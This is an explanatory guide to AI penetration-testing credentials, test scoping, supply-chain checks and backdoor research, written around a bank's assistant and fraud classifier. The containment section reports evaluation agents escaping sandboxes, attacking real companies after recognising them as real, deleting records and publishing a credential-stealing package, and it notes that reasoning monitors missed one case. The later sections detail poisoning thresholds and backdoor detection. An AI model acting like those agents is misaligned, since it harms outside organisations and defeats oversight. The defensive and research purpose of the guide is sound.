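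| COASP, EC-Council | Programme 15 March 2026; exam in beta | Proctored; 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical tasks in 6 h | $100 application fee; exam price varies | 2 years' security work or official training | 120 education credits every 3 years |
| PAPA, TCM Security | – | Practical, unproctored; 2 days plus 2 for the report | $249 with training | Beginner IT knowledge | Never |
| C-AI/MLPen, The SecOps Group | – | Practical; 8 models in 4 h, no report | £250, often discounted | – | – |
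| AI1, TryHackMe | – | Practical, unproctored; 13 scenarios in 48 h | – | No formal ones | 3 years |
| AIRTA+, Learn Prompting | – | – | – | – | 2 years |
| AIRTP+, Learn Prompting | – | – | – | For experienced professionals | 1 year |
| GAIPT, GIAC | General sale 9 February 2027 | Proctored, with practical lab tasks | Only with a course until general sale | – | – |

OffSec's *AI-300* gives the price of OSAI and estimates 50 to 100 hours of study. People who pass earn both OSAI, which doesn't expire, and OSAI+, which expires unless they complete one of three forms of continuing education. Employers who see only "OSAI" on a CV should therefore check the year it was earned.

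Expiry matters because the field changes so fast. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, dates from 2024, and OffSec, Hack The Box and GIAC already cover attacks on it in their courses or exams. A PAPA certification earned in 2026 will still be valid in 2036, even if testers are attacking different systems by then.

### Which attacks each one covers

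The training for OSAI and COAE covers largely different attacks. OffSec's OSAI syllabus has 11 modules. Seven teach attacks on agents, multi-agent systems, retrieval, embeddings, tool connections, the supply chain and infrastructure. The other four cover an introduction, reconnaissance, threat modelling and a final exercise. Neither the module titles nor their descriptions mention classifier evasion.

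Hack The Box's *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available* lists 12 modules on COAE's path, three of which have "evasion" in their titles. Those three have 63 of the path's 230 sections (27%), according to Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer*, while the module on prompt injection has 12 sections. The path covers agents much less than OSAI does. A 14-section module on applications and systems includes MCP, but no module is about retrieval or about several agents working together.

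Titles of certification objectives can be misleading. One of GIAC's objectives for GAIPT is called "Reconnaissance and Evasion in AI Systems", but its description mentions only identifying AI services and listing what an attacker could reach. OffSec writes about staying stealthy, which means avoiding defenders' notice, not fooling a classifier.

In the next table, "module" means the issuer has a module, exam section or objective mainly about the attack. "Topic" means the attack appears within something broader or in a list of topics. A dash means the attack doesn't appear by name in the published outline. The C-AI/MLPen entries are based on what m8sec studied for that certification.

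| Credential | Evasion | Training-data poisoning | Model extraction | Membership inference | Prompt injection | Agents and retrieval | Infrastructure and supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI | – | Topic | – | – | Topic | Module | Module |
| COAE | Module | Module | – | Topic | Module | Topic | Module |
| COASP | Topic | Module | Topic | Topic | Module | Module | Module |
| PAPA | – | – | – | – | Topic | Topic | – |
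| C-AI/MLPen | – | Topic | – | – | Topic | Topic | – |
| AI1 | – | – | – | – | Module | Module | Module |
| AIRTA+ and AIRTP+ | – | – | – | – | Topic | – | – |
| GAIPT | – | – | – | – | Module | Module | Module |

Every credential in the table includes prompt injection, but only COAE and COASP clearly include evasion or membership inference. Only COASP lists model extraction by name. COAE candidates should at least be introduced to the idea, since ch3ngo reports that an early module covers OWASP's machine-learning list, which includes model theft. AI1's "Data Poisoning" section is about documents planted in a retrieval store, so the table counts it under retrieval.

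OSAI also has a module on embeddings that fits none of the columns well. It teaches *embedding inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. If the bank's retrieval store held customers' letters as well as fee tables, a thief who copied only the embeddings might recover some of what the letters said.

For the bank, this suggests an OSAI holder for the assistant and a COAE holder for the fraud classifier. COAE is an imperfect match, though, because its longer evasion modules deal mostly with images, where an attacker can alter almost any pixel. A thief can choose the amount and hour of a payment but can't change the account's history, so a COAE holder would have to adapt the method to inputs the attacker only partly controls.

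Gradient attacks, the subject of COAE's second evasion module, may also matter less in practice than their share of the course suggests, since Microsoft's red team has succeeded with simpler techniques. But the bank can at least give a tester the access to its own classifier that these attacks require.

An exam also may not cover its whole syllabus. OSAI's course has seven modules of attacks, but its exam has only five AI targets, and a candidate can skip one and still pass. Unless OffSec combines attacks from different modules on a single target, each exam leaves at least two modules untested. COASP's five practical challenges leave even more material untested outside the multiple-choice questions.

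### AI credentials that test something else

CompTIA's SecAI+ is mainly about protecting AI systems and using AI in security work. The exam has at most 60 questions in 60 minutes, which leaves hardly any time for candidates to carry out attacks. It covers four domains, weighted at 17, 40, 24 and 19%. The first objective in the 40% domain, "Securing AI Systems", is to use threat-modelling resources such as ATLAS and the two OWASP lists (CompTIA, 2025). A holder should therefore know the vocabulary of an AI test and be able to discuss the results.

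AAISM, from the professional association ISACA, is for managers. Its exam outline includes setting up procedures for AI incidents, choosing security metrics and maintaining rules for acceptable use. The bank might want an AAISM holder to commission the penetration test and make sure the problems it finds are fixed.

Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) covers quality, not security, although its name makes it easy to confuse with a penetration-testing credential. It comes from ISTQB, which certifies software testers. According to iSQI's *ISTQB® Certified Tester*, the version 2.0 exam has 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes, and candidates need 29 of 44 points and ISTQB's Foundation Level certificate.

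A CT-AI holder could measure how many thefts a bank's fraud classifier misses in ordinary use. A penetration tester looks for thefts designed to evade the classifier, which can succeed even when its average performance is good. Still, CT-AI candidates learn to calculate and interpret a model's performance figures, which conventional penetration-testing courses don't teach.

GIAC has other certifications similar to GAIPT. GAIPS covers auditing and securing generative AI applications, and GIAC scheduled it for general sale from 28 July 2026. GASAE certifies people who build automated security workflows with AI. The skills it validates include automated imitation of attackers, but AI is the tester's tool in this work, not the target. Belt warns that some of the "offensive AI" branding from SANS and GIAC refers to using AI as a tool in this way.

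In September 2025, GIAC and SANS promised four AI certifications by the end of 2026, on subjects from offensive AI to AI-driven operations. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, hopes to begin beta testing an AI security credential in early 2027, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026). In July it was still recruiting volunteers to help decide what the exam should cover, so it is not yet clear how much of it will involve attacking systems.

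### What nobody outside the companies knows

None of the issuers gives a pass rate or number of holders in its exam descriptions. Without a pass rate, a claim that an exam is "rigorous" is only advertising. Even a very low pass rate wouldn't prove the claim, since it could result from poor preparation rather than a hard exam.

The number of OSAI holders matters more immediately to a client. OffSec opened its first OSAI exam date on 15 July 2026 and takes up to ten business days to mark a report, so nobody is likely to have earned the credential by exam before the second half of July. A bank that insists on an OSAI holder in late 2026 might exclude nearly every good tester, including people who have attacked AI systems for years.

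Independent reviews are scarce, and most come from people with reason to be pleased. Belt and m8sec both passed the exams they describe, and people who fail or give up are probably less likely to write about it. *Paul Campbell's Experience in the OSAI Early Access Program* is a customer testimonial that OffSec, the seller, chose and published. It quotes Campbell as saying that OSAI gave him the ability and tools to test AI, which is useful as one person's opinion of the training but isn't an independent assessment of the exam.

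The issuers' confidentiality rules limit what even a frank reviewer can say about the exams. Hack The Box forbids holders to publish exam scenarios or solutions, and Belt notes that it can revoke the credentials of those who do. OffSec also prohibits discussing its exams online. These rules are reasonable, because candidates who have seen a leaked exam could pass without the skills it tests. But the rules also prevent a COAE holder from telling an employer whether the exam included evading a classifier, or how hard that was.

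## Accredited testing firms, and who asks for a certificate

A bank that can't find an OSAI holder can still check the testing firm's accreditation. CREST launched two AI accreditations for firms in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse. *AI-Enabled Penetration Testing*, launched in July, covers how a firm uses AI in its own work. *Security Testing of AI*, launched in August, assesses whether a firm can test AI systems, so it is the relevant one for the bank.

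### How a firm uses AI in its own tests

CREST opened applications for the July scheme with two additions to its standards, described in its announcement (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 of the general requirements for firms covers how a firm governs its use of AI and how open it is about that use. The optional Annex B of the penetration-testing standard covers the use of AI during tests. According to Solusec (2026), one of the first firms to pass, the assessment covers how a firm governs its AI, protects client data and keeps a qualified person in charge of the work.

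The bank should probably worry most about client data, since a tester could paste customer records into an outside company's chatbot to finish a report faster. CREST surveyed 26 providers of threat-led tests, which imitate the methods of real attackers. According to Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026), 92% said that sending client information to an external AI service requires the client's explicit approval, and 62% said the same of autonomous testing by AI. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing allows it. The survey is small, but it suggests some terms for the bank's contract, such as which AI services may receive its data, where they keep it and whether they may train models on it.

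No firm held CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing when it launched in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, expected the first firm to be accredited within a month. By 3 September, ten firms were accredited, including JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and ImmuniWeb. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists all ten.

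Accrediting ten firms in about five weeks is fast. The firms may have been well prepared, since more than 50 CREST members had already started the process by launch day. The requirements may also be easy to meet, but that is hard for an outsider to judge because CREST's announcement gives no figures for firms that applied and failed.

Benson says the accreditation comes under CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes, which gives clients some recourse. But the accreditation isn't evidence that any of the ten firms can attack the bank's assistant.

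### Whether a firm can test AI systems

*CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) lists what CREST assesses for Security Testing of AI: a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods and tools, its governance and quality controls, how it identifies risks specific to AI, and the evidence for its conclusions.

The standard treats the whole system as the target, which for the bank's assistant means the system prompt, the document store, the tools and APIs, and any other system that the model's output affects, such as payments. A firm that only tried to make the assistant write something offensive would leave most of this untested.

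Firms must also hold CREST's ordinary Penetration Testing Accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This seems sensible because much of the assistant is ordinary software. Firms that aren't CREST members can apply too, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 28 July 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
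| What CREST assesses | How the firm uses AI in its own tests | Whether the firm can test clients' AI systems |
| Typical concern | A tester gives customer records to an outside AI service | A tester misses a hostile invoice that triggers a payment |
| Link to ordinary accreditation | Optional module within it | Firm must hold it or apply for both |
| Firms named as accredited | Ten by 3 September | None in the launch coverage |

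The bank's fraud classifier may be outside the August scheme. Simpson, writing before the launch, called the coming requirements "technology-agnostic", but Tarre describes an accreditation for testing systems built on generative AI and large language models, and a fraud classifier is neither. Unless the standard is broader than its launch publicity, a firm could earn the accreditation without ever having evaded a classifier, and the bank would have to ask about that experience separately.

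It's also unclear how CREST judges individual testers. IoT Insider and Tarre both list practitioner competence among the criteria, but neither explains what a firm has to produce as proof. CREST might accept a certification such as OSAI, one of its own exams, a record of past AI tests or the firm's internal training, which would be very different levels of evidence. Sims, writing about the July additions in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards*, says CREST offers its accreditation standards for download. If the August standard is available too, a buyer should read its wording on competence before relying on the accreditation.

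CREST doesn't seem to have an AI testing exam for individuals. Shortly before the August launch, CREST's AI Hub listed standards for firms, a charter, research and a working group, but no such exam. More standards for firms were on the way, including some for the use of AI in incident response and threat intelligence.

Two member firms welcomed the August launch, and one of them, Sentrium Security, said it intended to apply. In September, Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* mentioned both the July and August schemes but named no firm that had passed the August one. So a salesperson who says "we're CREST-accredited for AI" in late 2026 is quite likely to mean the July scheme.

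The bank should ask which accreditation the firm holds and who will do the work. It could also ask each tester what AI systems they have attacked, and request a past report with the client's details removed. The bank would learn more from a report that describes an injected document causing an unwanted action than from either accreditation.

### Certificates for the AI product

The assistant's supplier might offer a certificate for the product itself instead of a penetration test. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes fairly close to a penetration test. Before an agent gets a certificate, independent auditors review its code, configuration and logs, and it undergoes testing with thousands of hostile prompts.

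AIUC carries out the technical evaluations itself, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that announced its accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor in November. The auditors don't write or run those prompts, so their accreditation shows that they can audit an agent, but not that they can attack one. Sensiba earned full accreditation through a "witness audit", in which AIUC observed it auditing a real customer's product. Watching people do the job is a good way to assess them, but nothing in the launch coverage suggests that CREST does this for its August scheme.

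BSI, the British standards body, has a test for finished language-model applications, including chatbots and retrieval systems. It measures qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. An assistant could do well on all of these and still be tricked into paying a thief by an invoice written to manipulate it.

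### What the UK requires

The UK government requires qualified testers for work under its CHECK scheme, which covers public bodies and critical infrastructure. Since November 2024, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) has required professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council in place of a list of approved exams, so passing an exam such as CREST's CRT is no longer enough by itself. Team members need the Council's Security Testing title at Practitioner level, and team leaders need it at Principal level or higher. Everyone needs government security clearance.

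None of these requirements mentions AI. The standard has two annexes on what a test must include, one for infrastructure and one for web applications. The web annex requires testers to evaluate OWASP's top ten web risks, but there is no equivalent for either of OWASP's AI lists. (A language model does appear in the footnotes, where the NCSC credits one with generating the definitions on which it based its own.)

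A client could still use the general rules to ask for AI skills. A CHECK team must have the right mix of expertise for the target's component technologies, and it must test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the agreed scope. Prompt injection is surely an obvious vulnerability in a chat assistant. If a department asked for only a web test of its assistant, the firm would have to explain why this was inadequate and record that advice in the report. But the firm makes that judgement, and a team with no AI experience may not realise that a web test is inadequate. The NCSC reviews the standard every autumn for publication in February, so it could add an AI annex without waiting for a new law.

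The government's own job profiles follow the same pattern. UK Government Security's *Security (Penetration) Testing Principal* calls for the Council's highest title, Chartered, and its learning pathway consists of one CREST certification in simulated attacks. The profile includes no AI credential.

Banks also have CBEST, the scheme for threat-led tests of UK financial firms. The Bank of England's guide to the scheme, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, covers CREST's accreditation process and certified individuals. A bank that has been through CBEST probably already knows CREST firms, but its testers may not have attacked a language model.

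The UK has considered a register for people who check AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers *AI assurance*, which includes any independent check on whether an AI system is trustworthy. The department counted 524 companies in this market in 2024. It compared three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering professionals, certifying their processes, and accrediting firms. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the department prioritised the first option and left the other two as longer-term goals.

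Accrediting firms would be difficult for now because it depends on technical standards, which ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says are still few and narrow. The roadmap also dates from the Starmer government, which GOV.UK lists as ending in 2026, so its successor may have other plans. The roadmap doesn't require anyone to hold a credential.

### What the US and the EU require

The US Department of Defense is the large employer most likely to ask for a certification by name. Its 8140 rules assign cyber jobs to work roles and set out the qualifications for each, including approved commercial certifications. The department approves each certification individually, so an AI exam doesn't count just because an older exam from the same company does. Candidates should check the current list for the exam's exact name. The AI-testing exams are so new that they may well not be on it yet.

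NIST's NICE Framework, which often comes up alongside 8140, is a shared vocabulary for describing the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity work. An employer can use it to write a job description for an AI tester, but it doesn't require the tester to hold any certification.

The EU AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, to test them and protect them against attack. Article 15 mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The Act doesn't require the tester to hold a particular certification in either case.

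Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Biometric Update reports that the EU has moved the deadline for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The bank's fraud classifier would probably be exempt even then, because the credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Some high-risk systems also need approval from an outside body before they can go on sale. BSI is preparing to assess biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, and is running a pilot while it seeks official designation. The procedure includes reviewing the technical documentation, the developer's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. The requirement applies to the product and the body that assesses it, and doesn't oblige the developer to hire a tester with an OSAI or a COAE.

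Outside government, clients and employers decide whether to ask for a certificate. Employers often treat ISC2's certifications as a proxy for knowledge and experience, according to Axios. ISC2 added questions about AI to all nine of its certifications in 2025, and its chief executive says members and employers kept asking for a separate AI credential. This is some evidence of demand, but it comes from an organisation that plans to sell the credential.

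### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Before accrediting a certifier under it, an independent national accreditor, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, checks that the certifier assesses candidates fairly and consistently, keeps its exams secure, handles appeals and manages conflicts of interest.

Most sellers of AI-testing exams also sell the training, which ISO/IEC 17024 treats as a threat to impartiality that the certifier has to control. Hack The Box would presumably have to justify requiring candidates, under its general rules, to finish its own course before the exam. The standard also calls for certifiers to set rules for recertification, which would be a problem for PAPA because it never expires.

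ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation applies to specific certifications, so a long-established issuer may have it for an old exam but not for a new one. A buyer should look for the AI credential by name in the accreditor's public directory. COASP is unlikely to be listed while its exam is still in beta, as is GAIPT before it goes on general sale. That wouldn't necessarily count against them, because a new exam needs some candidates before anyone can judge how well it works. Even an accredited exam may not cover the right attacks, and it may be multiple-choice.

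ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI. It is easy to mistake for a testing accreditation because it is an ISO standard that involves AI and certificates. UKAS uses a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, to accredit the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI was the first it accredited. A testing firm that advertises "ISO-certified AI" may therefore have good policies on its own use of AI but no staff with experience of attacking models.

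## Scoping the test and checking where the model and data came from

Like any penetration test, a test of the bank's assistant starts with a written scope. Agreeing on the scope takes longer than usual because other companies own parts of the system.

### Permission, budget and findings

The bank can authorise attacks on its own web application, document store, payment tool and fraud classifier, but not on the supplier's language model or the cloud host's servers. The supplier's terms may forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and its abuse monitoring can't easily distinguish a tester from a criminal. If the supplier suspended the bank's account during the test, the live assistant would go offline for customers. So the tester should get the supplier's written permission, use a separate account and key, and check the cloud host's rules on what its customers may test. If a tool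 calls a third company's service, such as a credit-reference agency, that company must also agree, or the service stays out of scope.

The *query budget* is the number of messages the tester may send. Suppose the tester plans to try 60 attacks on the assistant, 40 times each, to estimate how often each one works. That makes 2,400 conversations, and at five model calls per conversation, the bank pays for 12,000 calls. If the bank allows only a tenth of that, the tester has to drop attacks or try each one four times, and the report should mention the smaller budget next to any claim that an attack failed. The fraud classifier is cheaper to test because the bank can give the tester a copy to query without limit.

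The bank and the tester also need to agree in advance which harms count as findings. An unauthorised payment counts, as does another customer's balance appearing in the chat. A rude poem is harder to classify, because it might embarrass the bank but some clients would consider it a waste of the testers' time. A leaked system prompt may not matter unless it contains a secret or makes another attack easier. If these questions are left until the report arrives, the two sides will probably argue about severity instead of fixing the problems.

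A test that uses invented customers may still expose real personal data, such as somebody's letter returned from the retrieval store. The scope should require the tester to stop there, keep only enough to prove the problem, and inform a named person at the bank. It should also set a date for deleting the evidence. The supplier may have kept a copy of the conversation in its logs, so the bank has to ask the supplier to delete that too.

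### Mapping the system and identifying the model

The tester then lists the system's components and marks its *trust boundaries*, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to something with more authority. OffSec includes trust boundaries in the threat-modelling module of its OSAI course. For the bank, assuming it downloaded its embedding model from a public repository, the map might look like this:

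| Component | Who controls it | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface and system prompt | Bank | Customers' messages join the bank's instructions |
| Document store and embedding model | Bank, using a downloaded model | Anyone who can add a document can put text in front of the language model |
| Language model | Supplier | Customers' data leaves the bank |
| Payment tool | Bank | Text written by a model becomes a request to move money |
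| Fraud classifier | Bank | Customers' payments become future training data |
| Servers, storage and keys | Cloud host and bank | Anyone with write access can replace a model or its data |

The easiest way to identify the language model is to ask the bank, which should know the name and version from its contract. In a black-box test, the tester has to infer it. Asking the assistant is unreliable, because the system prompt may give it a different name and models sometimes get their own names wrong. Error messages and response headers are better evidence. The tester can also send the same unusual questions to the assistant and to several candidate models, then compare the answers, though the bank's system prompt will change some of the assistant's answers.

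The model version matters because an attack that works on one version may fail on the next, and a supplier may update its model in the middle of a test. A sensible precaution is to send the same few prompts every morning. If the answers change sharply overnight, the tester should ask the supplier why before combining results from both days.

### Containing an agent

The assistant can make payments, so if the tester's hostile invoice works, real money moves. To prevent this, the bank should provide a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment tool connected to test accounts. The tool should run the same code as the real one, because a substitute that accepts every request would not show whether the real tool asks for confirmation. The tester then blocks all outgoing traffic except to the supplier's model, and makes sure the copy's keys give no access to anything outside the test.

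Testers also use agents to carry out attacks, as OffSec encourages OSAI candidates to do. These agents need even tighter containment because testers instruct them to break into systems.

Several such agents reached real organisations in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. In each case, the model's task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic set no limits in its prompts on where to look, and told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access,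 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

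In September, Anthropic published a follow-up describing a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar had already criticised Anthropic for taking roughly three months to notice the earliest incident then known. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until August.

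In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The September follow-up retreats from this. Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving a third model, Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, on the other hand, attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. A written scope therefore helps with some models, but a tester can't rely on an agent to obey it. (METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate, so these conclusions may change again.)

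Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, lists the precautions it now asks of outside testers:

- Check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision first.
- State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks elsewhere.
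- Monitor each run live, and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

Anthropic also recommends writing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can be wrong, as it was here, and the agent may then treat everything it finds as part of the exercise.

Conventional testers would recognise most of these precautions, but the monitoring is less familiar. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Network logs don't depend on the model's reasoning, so a competent tester watches where the agent connects as well as what it writes.

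Some tests need internet access, so the tester can't seal the environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. Testers running this kind of test need a network that blocks all addresses except those on a permitted list, and someone ready to stop the run.

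### Checking the supply chain

The tester also has to find out where each component came from and who could have changed it on the way. A model consists of weights and the code that uses them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with either.

Tampered code is ordinary malware that an attacker can hide in a model file or its metadata, so that it runs when somebody loads the model. Python's *pickle* format, long a common way to save models, allows this by design. The newer *safetensors* format stores the weights without executable code, so a tester should note which format each file uses. The tester should scan any file in a risky format for malware and open it only on an isolated machine. If the bank's embedding model came as a pickle file, whoever uploaded it may have been able to run programs on the bank's server since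 the bank installed it.

A digital signature on a model's weights file shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. If the file isn't signed, the tester can compare its *hash*, a short string computed from its contents, with one the publisher has posted elsewhere. But a publisher can sign a model or post its hash without knowing that it contains a backdoor, so neither check shows that the weights are safe.

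The same applies to *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model to specialise it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites research in which adapters preserved a model's normal performance but still activated a backdoor when the trigger appeared. If a bank checks its main model carefully and then adds a stranger's adapter, it undoes much of that work.

Datasets can change after approval. Some contain web addresses instead of files, so an attacker who buys one of the addresses can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, this way for about $60. The tester should check whether the bank stored its own copy of the data and recorded a hash.

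Software packages are a familiar risk, and the Mythos 5 incident is a well-documented example. In that exercise, the model found setup instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

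The same attack could work on the bank if the fraud team's setup guide contains a misspelt or abandoned package name. A tester can compare every name in the bank's installation files with the registry. The bank should also pin the exact version and hash of each package, and install the packages from an internal copy that somebody has reviewed.

Finally, the tester looks for exposed model servers. If the bank runs its classifier on a server that accepts requests without a login, outsiders can practise evading the classifier or query it to recover its parameters. If the server also accepts new model files, an intruder can replace the classifier with one that lets every theft through, without having to poison the training data.

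### How little poisoned data it takes

Even if all the files are authentic, the model could still have learned from poisoned data. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Language models train on so much text that even 0.1% would be an enormous amount to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared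 and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The attack didn't succeed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, and the model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

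Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one added during *fine-tuning*, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The fine-tuning backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding a hundred times more clean fine-tuning data made little difference.

A model that writes gibberish would inconvenience the bank but wouldn't steal money. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

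A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack closer to theft. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The attack counted as successful if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on only 10.5% if it was a rare string of symbols.

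That 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with 2,500 documents containing the rare trigger, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens (pieces of words), close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. So about the same amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study but only occasionally produced a harmful action in Hu and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues didn't test such small amounts with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger than the rare one.

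An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for comments on public web pages by simulating the comments rather than posting them. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which automated posting could manage, and almost 400 million pages to get 500,000.

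The evidence conflicts on whether later training removes the poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor survived every stage of clean training, and the attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, rather than an action set off by a trigger. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened that preference more in larger models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of poison and added it at different stages. The bank shouldn't accept further training on clean data as proof that a model is safe.

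### What a tester can detect

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on normal tasks and never produced the attacker's command on one set of ordinary prompts. A black-box tester would have to guess the trigger phrase, and there are far too many possibilities to try.

A tester who has the model's files has more options, such as Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output much less random. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. But it works best when the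 trigger always produces the same response, and it can't examine a model that the bank reaches only through an API, such as the one behind its assistant.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. The tester then reads the prompts on which they differ most and looks for a common theme.

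One of their test models produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method scored 0.74 for its ranking of the ten most suspicious groups of prompts, on a scale where 1 is the ideal order and a random order scored 0.01. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger string, it scored 0.34. The researchers had included some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. A tester whose collection lacks such prompts could miss the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also searched a backdoored model of their own for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of them.

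No scanner can completely settle whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with a complete description of both, and shows how to construct one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of networks, in which the backdoored and honestly trained models are statistically almost identical. These proofs concern backdoors planted by whoever trains the model, not by a stranger posting comments. But if the bank had bought its fraud classifier from a contractor, inspecting the weights might never reveal whether the contractor had planted a backdoor.

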